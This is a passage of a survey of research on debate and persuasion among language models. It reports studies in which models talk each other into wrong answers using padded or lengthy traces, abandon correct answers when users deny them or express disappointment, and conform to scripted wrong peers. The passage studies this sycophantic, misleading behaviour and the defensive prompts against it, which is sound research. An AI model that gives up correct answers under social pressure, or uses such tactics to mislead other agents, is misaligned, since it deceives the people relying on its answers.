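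The researchers calculated these effective team sizes from agreement between answers, although the formula calls for correlation between errors. Accurate agents often agree simply because they are right, and this lowers the result. Two agents with independent errors, each right 87.2% of the time, would both be right on 76% of questions, so five such agents would have an effective team size of at most 1.24. Five agents that never erred would score exactly 1. The result for Qwen3-8B therefore shows that debate left almost no variety in the answers, but much of the gap between its effective team size and five is due to the model's accuracy.

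Thirty debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B agreed unanimously on 76% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Nearly two thirds of those unanimous answers, covering 48% of all the questions, were wrong. The study does not give this breakdown for the reasoning model.

The second study reports less harm from debate than the first. With thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy after debate was within two points of accuracy after self-correction on all three benchmarks. Both methods raised accuracy on GSM-Hard from 10% to between 26% and 28%. The initial accuracy was probably low partly because the instructions asked for the answer before the reasons. The same model had scored 25.6% in the earlier study, where the reasons came first. Revision gave the copies their first chance to answer after some working had been written out, a chance that a reasoning model has from its first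 answer.

### Rarely changing, yet converging

One study found that Qwen3-8B seldom changes its answer in a debate, and the other found that it converges more tightly than a model without thinking. Both can be true because agreement among the five copies was already about 0.91 before the debate began.

Agreement can rise from 0.91 to 0.983 with few changed answers. Suppose, for simplicity, that whenever the five copies disagree, they split four against one. Six of the ten pairs still agree in such a split, so an agreement of 0.91 means a split on about 22 questions in 100, and 0.983 means a split on about 4. The lone dissenter therefore has to switch to the majority answer on about 18 questions. That changes 3.6% of the 500 answers, which is in the range that the first study measured.

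Copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the model without thinking, began at about 0.96 on the same benchmark and fell to 0.91 after debate. They changed more answers than copies of the reasoning model did, but they did not all switch to the same answer, while the reasoning model's copies mostly moved toward the majority.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also model the speed of this process. If each agent reads $k$ others per round for $\tau$ rounds, and each of those holding the majority answer wins over a dissenter with probability $\alpha$, agreement becomes approximately

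$$\rho = 1-(1-\rho_0)(1-\alpha)^{k\tau},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the agreement before debate. With four others and two rounds of exchange, a rise from 0.91 to 0.983 implies that $\alpha$ is about 0.19. The formula also implies that reading twice as many agents has about the same effect as debating for twice as many rounds. The researchers confirmed this roughly for Qwen2.5-7B, but did not test it on the reasoning model.

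The evidence on debate between copies of a reasoning model is narrow, because both studies come from the same two researchers, use the same 8-billion-parameter model and have overlapping questions. In the second study, the software removed the reasoning traces, so the copies read at most 120 tokens of each other's reasons. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only alone, because their formula predicted that a team of copies would add almost nothing. Gemini answered 97.0% of the MMLU-Hard questions it was given correctly, which left little for a team to improve, but its 80.6% score on GSM-Hard left more room.

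### A theorem about expected belief

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical reason why a group can converge without becoming more accurate. In their model, an agent holds some units of belief in each possible answer, and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the units. After each round, the agent adds one unit for every answer it has read, including its own.

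Take an agent with 6 units for the right answer and 4 against, so that its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads one answer from a copy with the same beliefs. With probability 0.6 that answer is right, and the agent's belief rises to 7/11. With probability 0.4 it is wrong, and the belief falls to 6/11. The expected belief is

$$0.6\times\frac{7}{11}+0.4\times\frac{6}{11}=\frac{6.6}{11}=0.6.$$

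Choi and colleagues prove that, on average, no round of debate changes an agent's belief in the right answer, provided that the agents whose answers it reads have the same average belief in it. Such a process is called a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A single debate may still move toward the right answer or away from it, and early chance shifts in either direction tend to reinforce themselves.

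The theorem concerns the beliefs of individual agents, but in the same model debate uses extra tokens and makes the majority vote slightly less accurate. If five agents start with 6 units against 4, their independent votes produce a right majority 68.3% of the time. If they then read all five answers, update and vote again, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 67.5% of the time because the same sample has swayed all five.

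The paper's experiments mostly fit the theorem. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Choi and colleagues measured an average accuracy across seven benchmarks of 72.1% for one agent, 76.9% for a majority vote, and 73.8% for the best form of debate. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round on most benchmarks, as the theorem predicts. On formal logic, however, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds, a large departure from that prediction. None of the models tested was a reasoning model.

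Choi and colleagues also tried to make debate favor correct answers. When they used the answer key to keep every correct answer unchanged once it appeared, debate reached 82% to 84% accuracy, well above voting without debate. Without the key, they let agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the accuracy of a two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below voting without debate.

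### What a real argument changes

The proof depends on several assumptions, and debates can break each of them:

- An agent counts answers and ignores reasons, so a right answer with a proof has the same weight as a wrong one with a blunder.
- The agents it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This holds for identical copies that all read each other, but it can fail for a team of different models or when agents read only some of the others.
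- Every answer counts as a full unit of new evidence, even if it comes from a copy with the same training and the same blind spots.
- The possible answers are fixed in advance, and an answer in which nobody has any belief can never appear.

A good argument can violate the first assumption. If a right answer comes with a convincing proof and so counts as two units, the example agent's belief in the right answer rises to 8/12 when it reads a right answer and still falls to 6/11 when it reads a wrong one. Its expected belief then rises from 0.6 to 0.618. An argument can also violate the last assumption by leading to an answer no agent had proposed, as happened in some of the debates Du and colleagues published.

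The Ringelmann study gives direct evidence that agents do more than follow the majority. On GSM-Hard, copies of Qwen2.5-7B with a wrong answer adopted the majority's answer 79% of the time when the majority was right, while copies with a right answer adopted the majority's answer only 24% of the time when the majority was wrong. On MMLU-Hard the figures were 89% and 60%. If the copies had simply followed the majority, the two rates should have been about the same. Some of the difference may come from copies that found the right answer on a second try without being persuaded, which would explain why debate still did no better than self-correction.

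In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) looked for such effects using puzzles in which every argument can be checked. Each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. In one puzzle with exactly one spy, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. An agent might propose that both are knaves. However many agents agree, another can refute this by pointing out that Rachel's statement would then be true, which is impossible for a knave.

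The agents, usually three, first solved the whole puzzle alone. They then discussed one character at a time and could revise their answer for that character after each discussion. A majority vote decided each character's role. Wu and colleagues varied the team, the order and length of the discussion, the difficulty of the puzzle, and whether the agents could see each other's confidence.

In one study, success depended mainly on how well the individual models reasoned and how diverse the team was. The order of discussion and whether confidence scores were visible mattered little. Effective teams overturned wrong majorities, which a group that only counted answers would have no systematic way to do. The best predictor of improvement was reasoning based on whether the arguments were valid.

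This is evidence that debate can be more than a vote that takes extra compute, but it is weaker evidence about copies of one reasoning model, because the standard team mixed three different models, including GPT-5 nano at medium reasoning effort. A team of three GPT-5 nano copies was one of the comparisons. When all three agents chose different roles for a character, GPT-5, a stronger model, broke the tie, so some right answers may have come from outside the team.

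The puzzles also suit debate unusually well because a single contradiction can eliminate a wrong answer. By contrast, a copy that has made a mistake in multiplying large numbers may have to redo the whole calculation to find it. Even so, Wu and colleagues observed that pressure from the majority suppressed independent correction. The only agent with the right answer can give way before the others have examined its argument.

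## How one agent's written reasoning persuades another

The copies in those debates read only short excerpts of each other's reasons. A reasoning model could instead send its whole trace. This would help a group whose agents are persuaded by good arguments, but it could hurt one whose agents give way to long or confident messages. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, studied this by having models talk each other out of correct answers.

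### Seven models in ten modes

Seven models, run in ten modes, tried to persuade each other in pairs. Five were reasoning models: o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-2.5-flash, Qwen3-32B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B. The last three also ran with thinking turned off. The other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, were instruction-tuned.

The factual questions came from MMLU, a test with four options per question. Zhao and colleagues used only questions that the listener had first answered correctly. They made the right answer option A and had the persuader argue for option D, which was wrong. They told the persuader to assume that D was "completely true" and to explain why it made sense. The listener read the question and the persuader's message, then answered with a single letter. For matters of opinion, the team used 1,000 claims that a listener could support, oppose or be neutral about. The persuader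 tried to move the listener by one step, such as from support to neutral.

The persuasion rate is the share of trials in which the listener switches to the answer the persuader argues for, and the remain rate is the share in which it keeps its original answer. If the listener switches to D in 46 of 100 trials, stays with A in 50 and chooses something else in 4, the persuasion rate is 46% and the remain rate is 50%. On the factual questions, every successful persuasion is an error, so the experiment measures how well listeners resist wrong answers but not how readily they accept correct ones.

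In one published trial, the question was which animals' influenza viruses had caused most pandemics, and the persuader argued for humans. In its reasoning trace, the listener went through the persuader's points, reasoned that a pandemic starts when a virus adapts to humans, and settled on humans as its answer. It set aside where the viruses came from, which was the subject of the question.

### Two effects of thinking

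Showing the listener the persuader's reasoning trace raised the persuasion rate on factual questions by 21 points on average. When the listener saw only the final message, turning on thinking changed the persuader's success by −8.7 points for Gemini, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that thinks about a wrong answer may include conflicting points in its message.

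Thinking also made listeners harder to mislead. It lowered the persuasion rate by 3.4 points when the persuader's trace was hidden and by 10.4 points when it was shown. The larger reduction was only about half the average increase in persuasion from showing a trace. Asking the instruction-tuned models to "think step by step" helped them only slightly.

Weaker listeners were easier to persuade, but stronger persuaders were not much more successful than weaker ones. If listeners were mainly judging the quality of arguments, the persuader's ability should have made more difference.

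### Replacing the trace with padding

To find out what made the trace persuasive, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other text and left the rest of the message unchanged. They tested one pair of models, in which Hunyuan-7B in thinking mode tried to persuade Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions.

| Text in place of the trace | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The real trace | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding tokens | 62.3% |
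| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Gemini's trace on the same question | 32.4% |

The padding, random tokens and repeated conclusion were each as long as the reasoning trace they replaced. The real trace raised the persuasion rate by 19.5 points and padding raised it by 16, so most of the gain did not depend on reasoning in the trace. Random tokens did almost as well, so the effect was probably not specific to the padding token. The repeated conclusion, which also contained no reasons, raised the rate more than the real trace did.

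A message needs little content to benefit from length, but Gemini's trace is an exception which shows that content can also undo that benefit. The trace dealt with the right question, yet it lowered the persuasion rate to 14 points below the rate with no trace. Its length cannot explain this, because even 20 tokens of padding left the rate at 47.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Contradiction seems more likely, since Gemini is a stronger model than Hunyuan. If its trace expressed doubts about the wrong answer, it would have given the listener a reason to keep the right one.

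Zhao and colleagues attribute the main result to a length bias, meaning that the listener finds longer messages more convincing. But padding could also distract the listener by putting hundreds of junk tokens between the question and its reply. A small model might then repeat the letter the persuader named instead of giving the answer it would have given alone. To separate these explanations, one could add the same junk to a message that takes no side and count how often the listener still switches away from the right answer.

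The team also varied the length of the filler.

| Filler | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0% | 52.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

Longer filler was more persuasive in every row. Restating the conclusion had a large effect of its own. A restatement of twenty tokens, roughly one sentence, raised the persuasion rate by 16 points, as much as replacing the whole trace with padding did.

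Repeating the conclusion within the filler made little difference. Zhao and colleagues fixed the filler at 362 tokens, the average length of a real trace, stated the conclusion between one and ten times, and padded the rest. The persuasion rate stayed between 72% and 75%, regardless of where the conclusion appeared. One more statement of the conclusion, together with length, increased persuasion.

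### Empty text and plausible errors

Some other models respond to empty text differently from Qwen2.5-7B. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models a wrong answer from one peer, presented in four ways. The peer stated the answer, asserted that it was correct, added generic text that did not help solve the problem, or gave a plausible but wrong argument about the question.

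| Share adopting the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The rates are high partly because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the differences within each column are more informative. Compared with a bare assertion, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer, made almost no difference to Qwen3-Plus, and halved the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A plausible wrong argument misled all three models most often. It was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, but extra length had not helped to mislead Qwen3-Plus or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the argument's content probably explains most of its effect on those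 two models.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested the effect of length using real arguments instead of padding. One of five advisers argued for a wrong answer, at lengths from one sentence to three paragraphs, and a separate agent made the decision. On questions about social bias, the longest arguments lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 3 to 4 points compared with the shortest. Qwen2.5-14B lost about 10 points on questions that gave enough information to settle the answer, and hardly changed on ambiguous ones. The effect is smaller than in the padding experiment, perhaps because the other four advisers were trying to answer correctly. Longer arguments can also make more points, so this test does not isolate the effect of length.

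In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) split the messages in an ordinary debate into answers and reasoning. Showing Qwen3.5-9B only a peer's final answer multiplied the odds of that answer, relative to the model's own, by about 1.8. Showing it only the peer's reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence on Qwen3.5-9B and 60% on Gemma-4-E4B. However, the researchers removed only the line with the final answer, so the reasoning could still name the answer. The reasoning's share may therefore include some of the effect that Zhao and colleagues got from restating a conclusion.

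Batra and colleagues also forced listeners that would later change their answers to respond before they had written any reasoning of their own. Qwen3.5-9B already gave its eventual new answer in 65.4% of these cases, compared with 22.3% when copies of the model reconsidered without seeing their peers. The corresponding figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. Much of what these listeners wrote after reading a peer therefore justified a change that had already happened, which may be one reason why thinking only partly protects a listener.

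### Messages that pass through other agents

In a chain, agent A tries to persuade agent B, and B then writes a message to agent C arguing for whatever answer B then holds. A's influence should weaken along the chain because both steps must succeed. If each step succeeds half the time, independently of the other, the chain succeeds a quarter of the time.

Zhao and colleagues found that arguments on many factual questions became less persuasive when another model relayed them. Arguing directly, Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan with its thinking mode off in 54.2% of trials, but in only 19.6% when Llama-3-8B relayed the argument. The researchers suggest that Llama-3-8B, the weaker model, failed to reconstruct the reasoning.

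On matters of opinion, an argument passed along a chain of agents sometimes persuaded the last agent more effectively than a direct message from the first. For this to happen, the agent in the middle must be easy to persuade and better than the first at persuading the last. In the longer chains, Llama-3-8B was the first agent and DeepSeek-R1 was the last.

| Number of steps | Opinions | Factual questions |
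|---|---|---|
| One (direct) | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Two | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| Three | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| Three, intermediate agents swapped | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Four | 21.2% | 5.7% |

Swapping the agents in the three-step chain lowered the persuasion rate on opinions by 9.5 points, a larger change than the gain from adding the third step. These figures therefore depend too much on the particular agents to support a rule about the best chain length. They also measure deliberate persuasion, which may spread differently from an accidental factual error in a workflow.

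### Attention and a defensive prompt

A language model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens as it produces the next one. In a case study of Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues found that each token of the persuader's conclusion received an average of 0.63% of the attention in the final layer, compared with 0.03% for each token of the explanation. When they masked the key tokens of the conclusion, the model was no longer persuaded.

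These figures are weaker evidence of superficial judgment than they seem. A 300-token explanation would still receive 9% of the attention in total, about as much as a 14-token conclusion. Masking the conclusion can also remove the letter the persuader recommends, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Messages may also influence a model by routes other than attention. When Batra and colleagues blocked all attention to the peers' messages, the influence disappeared in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but about a fifth of it remained in Qwen3.5-9B, which has layers that carry information forward in another way.

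Zhao and colleagues then tried a defensive prompt that told the listener to identify misleading or irrelevant statements in the message, explain why they should not affect its answer, and decide from the facts and its own knowledge. With Llama-3-8B as the persuader, the prompt clearly lowered the persuasion rate and raised the remain rate across several listeners. But the persuader was wrong in every trial, so a listener that ignored all messages would have had a perfect score. The prompt also let the listener write out an evaluation before answering, which the standard instructions forbade. Zhao and colleagues warn that the prompt can suppress useful changes of mind and that a persuader could adapt to it.

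Hao and colleagues measured this drawback with a similar prompt that encouraged GPT-4o to judge independently. They first used the answer key to select listeners that had started with the right answer and were at high risk of abandoning it, and the prompt raised this group's accuracy by 14.6 points. They then applied the prompt without the key to the 20% of cases in which a listener seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and beneficial ones by 2.1 points. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points, with an uncertainty range from −3.5 to +2.0. The prompt made listeners more resistant to right answers as well as wrong ones, and doing better would require some independent sign of who was right.

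### Traces, summaries or bare answers

If agents are easily swayed by the amount of text they read, a designer might let them exchange only their answers. Hao and colleagues used five copies of GPT-4o to compare the options on 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The copies voted once, then revised their answers to disputed questions and voted again.

| What each copy saw before revising | Accuracy of the vote | Tokens per question |
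|---|---|---|
| No revision | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Only its own answer | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| The others' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Reading the others' reasoning helped individual copies. On the disputed questions, they were right 45.9% of the time, compared with 44.5% after seeing only the others' answers and 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But the group's vote was no more accurate than when the copies reconsidered alone, because it became right on 107 questions and wrong on 107 others, and the process used 57% more tokens. The test used one round and a model that does not write a reasoning trace, so the result may not extend to full traces.

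Sharing only answers also has a drawback, because answers alone are enough to make a group converge. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from different providers to judge whether computer programs were correct. On 280 programs, the judges were unanimous 43% of the time at first and about 94% after reading each other's verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. The figure was about 90% when they saw only the verdicts, and 84% when they reconsidered without any information about the others. On a similar set of programs, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point over three rounds of debate. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. Afterwards, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, with no dissent on any of them. Debate can remove the evidence that judges disagreed, which is another reason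 to save the first-round answers.

Agents need to share more than answers when they hold different pieces of the evidence. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites HiddenBench, a benchmark of such tasks, on which groups reached 30.1% accuracy across 15 models, while a single agent with all the evidence reached 80.7%. The groups failed to pool their facts, so limiting messages to answers alone would make the task impossible.

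A reasonable compromise is for agents to exchange relevant facts and a short argument that others can check, with the same length limit for every agent. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, notes that exchanging messages word for word preserves full traces for later inspection but adds redundancy and uses more tokens. A system could store the traces for inspection without showing them to the other agents.

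If agents do read each other's traces, it matters how those traces are labeled. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's text influenced a model considerably more when it was presented as the model's own earlier response. Inserting another agent's reasoning directly into a model's trace may be riskier still. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) cites experiments in which models tended to follow irrelevant, misdirecting or incorrect thoughts that researchers had inserted into their traces.

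Builders cannot exchange full traces from the leading commercial models anyway. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, omit it by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes similar optional summaries for its hosted models. Google's Gemini also provides summaries instead of raw thoughts, according to *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), so the Gemini "trace" that did so badly in the substitution experiment may have been a summary.

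Users of models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, can read and forward the complete reasoning trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software should return the trace from the company's own open-weight model. A team that combines open and closed models can therefore pass full traces from the open models to the closed ones, but not the other way.

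## Reasoning models told that their correct answer is wrong

Unlike the persuaders in those experiments, a user or another agent can tell a model that its answer is wrong without offering an argument. Two experiments seem to conflict on whether reasoning models then keep their correct answers. In one, most reasoning models kept at least 95% of their correct answers, on average, through eight rounds of challenges. In the other, three reasoning models lost more than a third of their correct answers after a single denial.

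### Eight challenges and one denial

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models 700 four-option text questions, with the instruction-tuned GPT-4o as the baseline. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight follow-up messages, one at a time and in random order. Two named a wrong answer. The other six asked "Are you sure?", disagreed, insulted the answer, expressed disappointment, claimed expertise, or reported that most people disagreed.

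| Model | Right at first | Still right after one challenge | Average over eight challenges | Wrong at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 97.4% | 98.9% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 5% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 7% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 99.2% | 97.1% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.9% | 96.5% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 97.7% | 96.3% | 13% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 96.5% | 95.0% | 20% |
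| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 98.3% | 89.9% | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 95.2% | 86.3% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | – | 91.3% | – |

The last three columns cover only the questions that a model first answered correctly, so the average includes no initial errors to repair. Li and colleagues nevertheless suggest that models whose average exceeds their initial accuracy used the extra rounds to repair errors.

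The main test used a score that adds up the correct answers $s_i$ and gives later rounds less weight, $\sum_i s_i\gamma^i$. Because $\gamma$ is below one half, a mistake in one round lowers the score more than mistakes in all later rounds combined. Eight of the nine reasoning models, all except Claude 4.5, scored significantly higher than GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 did so despite its lower average because it mostly abandoned correct answers in later rounds. It was still right on 98.3% of the questions after the first challenge and on 86.3% after the last.

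*Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of questions about images, covering university exams, mathematics with figures, and scientific charts. The researchers replied to each correct answer with one confident denial, such as "No, that's incorrect. Please verify your answer."

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers lost |
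|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 73.2% | 47.6% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% | 41.1% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.3% | 40.5% | 42% |

In one example, all three models correctly gave a radius of 5, then changed it to 4 when told they were wrong and gave new reasons for the wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues also built a harder benchmark of 1,025 questions, on which accuracy fell by more than 53 points. They favored questions on which these same models had abandoned correct answers, so the drop does not estimate how often models do this in general.

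### Why the results differ

The two experiments were scored differently, which hides part of the gap between their results. Zhu and colleagues reported that accuracy across all questions fell by 26 to 29 points, so the models lost 35% to 42% of their correct answers. In the other experiment, models lost only 1% to 5% of their correct answers after the first challenge.

The age of the models probably explains little of this. No model was tested in both experiments, but Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3% of its correct answers to one challenge, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same generation, lost 42%. Newer models also abandon correct answers to questions about images. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) had a user assert a particular wrong answer after a model had answered correctly. On average over five wordings, Grok 4.2 adopted the wrong answer in 11% of cases, Gemini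 3 Flash in 24%, GPT-5.4-Mini in 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 51%. They suggest that a model can gradually persuade itself to abandon its correct reading of an image.

Difficulty probably matters too. The models in the text experiment initially answered 82% to 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 61% to 78% on the three image sets. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of uncertainty by sampling 21 answers to each of 240 moral questions. A challenge changed a model's verdict 36 to 40 percentage points more often when its sampled answers were divided than when they all agreed. Most of the eleven models ran without visible reasoning.

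Huang and Zhang also asked for the answer again without any challenge, a control that both challenge experiments lacked. On long calculations, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in this control. Some of the losses on hard image questions may likewise come from answering twice.

Finally, wording can change which models look steady. In Huang and Zhang's moral questions, how much a model gave way to a contrary opinion was almost unrelated to how much it gave way to a challenge that named no alternative (average rank correlation −0.01). GPT-5-mini's verdicts moved by 38 points after a fairly confident opinion and by 5 after a mild challenge. "No, that's incorrect" also states as fact that the answer is wrong, while most of Li and colleagues' messages expressed doubt or disagreement.

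The two results are compatible. Zhu and colleagues did not test instruction-tuned models on the same questions, so they did not show that reasoning makes a model easier to mislead. Reasoning models can keep their correct answers more often than GPT-4o on text questions and still change many correct answers to wrong ones on harder questions about images.

### How models give way

The most reliable challenge was "I think the answer should be" followed by a wrong option, which had the highest or second-highest success rate for every model that Li and colleagues tested. Claims of expertise were the least effective for most models. Claude 4.5 was especially vulnerable to the claim that most people disagreed. In one published exchange, that claim alone led it to change its answer for the "Red Planet" from Mars to Venus. The GPT models were fairly resistant to claims of consensus, but more vulnerable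 to messages expressing disappointment or rudeness.

Most models that abandoned a correct answer later returned to it. The most common pattern was to keep a wrong answer for at least two rounds before returning to the right one. Claude 4.5 was wrong at least once on 52% of the questions, but right on 86% after the last round.

Li and colleagues also sorted failures into five modes and attributed half of the failures to self-doubt or social conformity. These labels explain less than they seem to, because they defined most modes by the message that came before the failure. For each model, the count for the fifth mode, "reasoning fatigue", exactly matches the count of answers that kept switching between right and wrong, so it is another name for that pattern.

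A model's written reasoning does not always change with its answer. According to *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), the most common failure of strong reasoning models under repeated pressure is to write a correct reasoning trace and then choose the wrong answer letter. On image questions, however, Islam and colleagues found that the reasoning and the answer nearly always became wrong together.

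A model's confidence in a correct answer poorly predicted whether it would keep that answer. Li and colleagues calculated confidence from the probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer, rather than asking the model how sure it was. The scores clustered around 93.5%, and their correlation with correctness was only 0.07. Models abandoned 9.3% of the correct answers in the least confident third and 6.2% in the most confident third. Adding the scores to the conversation did not help GPT-5.1. Its average accuracy was 98.3% with them, 98.5% without them and 98.9% with random numbers in their place.

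### Holding firm against right and wrong peers

Both challenge experiments, like the persuasion tests on factual questions, targeted only correct answers, so they could not measure receptivity, a model's willingness to accept correct input from others. An agent that ignored every message could never learn from the rest of its group. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) therefore tested models with peers who were right as well as peers who were wrong.

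Their 23 models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, first answered each question alone. They then saw it again with the answers of four scripted peers, who all agreed. Hussain and Nielbo expressed resistance and receptivity as rates:

$$\text{resistance}=\frac{\text{right answers kept against wrong peers}}{\text{right answers given alone}}$$

$$\text{receptivity}=\frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after right peers}}{\text{wrong answers given alone}}$$

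When four peers gave a wrong answer, the models adopted it on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly. The rate was 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts without offering options. With one wrong peer, the rates were 11.2%, 36.5% and 42.5%, respectively. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. But even when a model had kept its correct MMLU answer against one wrong peer, four wrong peers overturned it 14.7% of the time.

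Hussain and Nielbo then tried six ways of making models less conformist. The models had to answer immediately in five and reasoned first in the sixth.

| Change to the MMLU prompt | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| One peer dissents with another wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| Focus on the question and the facts | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| Act as a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% |
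| Change only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8% | 44.3% |
| Work through the question step by step first | 77.5% | 61.8% |

All five immediate-answer methods raised resistance and lowered receptivity. On a chart of the two rates, the methods and the unchanged prompt lie close to one descending line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier.

Moving along this line can make a group worse. Suppose that a lead agent writes the final answer after reading four peers who agree with each other. On 100 questions it disagrees with them, and it is right on 40 of these and they are right on 60. With the unchanged prompt, the group gets

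$$40\times0.749+60\times0.596=65.7$$

questions right on average. With the instruction to reconsider the question on its merits, it gets

$$40\times0.828+60\times0.443=59.7.$$

The more stubborn lead agent keeps three more correct answers but misses nine corrections. The group would have done slightly better, with a score of 60, if the lead had always deferred to its peers. The instruction helps only if the lead is right in at least 66% of such disagreements.

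The peers in these tests stated answers without arguments, so an agent told to change its answer only for a specific reason received no such reason, even when the peers were right. Its lower receptivity therefore does not show how it would respond to a good argument.

Step-by-step reasoning was the only method that raised both resistance and receptivity, though neither gain was statistically significant on MMLU as a whole. The gains came from subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer. In those subjects, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither rate changed much on subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing the pattern, but a rater who knew only the written rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. On GPQA, which the models found much harder, reasoning raised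 resistance by 4.7 points and lowered receptivity by 10.

Islam and colleagues found a similar contrast between tasks. They took cases in which a model had changed its correct answer under all five kinds of pressure and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the pressure. This restored the correct answer in 79.2% of the mathematics cases but only 31.4% of the pathology cases, where the answer depends more on reading the image than on a derivation.

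### Size, allies and group labels

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, studied which models conform and whose opinions they follow. They gave twelve instruction-tuned models (3 to 72 billion parameters) questions that each model had answered correctly alone. When seven scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time.

Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. Size mattered mainly because larger models could solve more of the tasks. Size by itself did not significantly predict conformity when models answered immediately, and Hussain and Nielbo also found no relation between size and conformity.

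In Solomon Asch's experiments, people conformed to a wrong majority about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. One such ally made little difference to the models, which conformed 14.1% of the time on average with an ally and 13.3% without. With an ally, all four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, while five smaller ones conformed more. Models with up to 4 billion parameters largely abandoned the wrong answer only when the allies were close to a majority.

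Hussain and Nielbo found a larger benefit from an ally on MMLU, where conformity fell from 22.8% to 15.3%. But their ally faced three wrong peers instead of six, and their models were mostly larger. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer hardly helped, so the benefit did not come merely from breaking unanimity.

Soffer and colleagues then labeled the peers as members of the model's own group or another one. The groups were AI assistants and humans, different model families, or "Blue" and "Green".

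| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from own group | Ally from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
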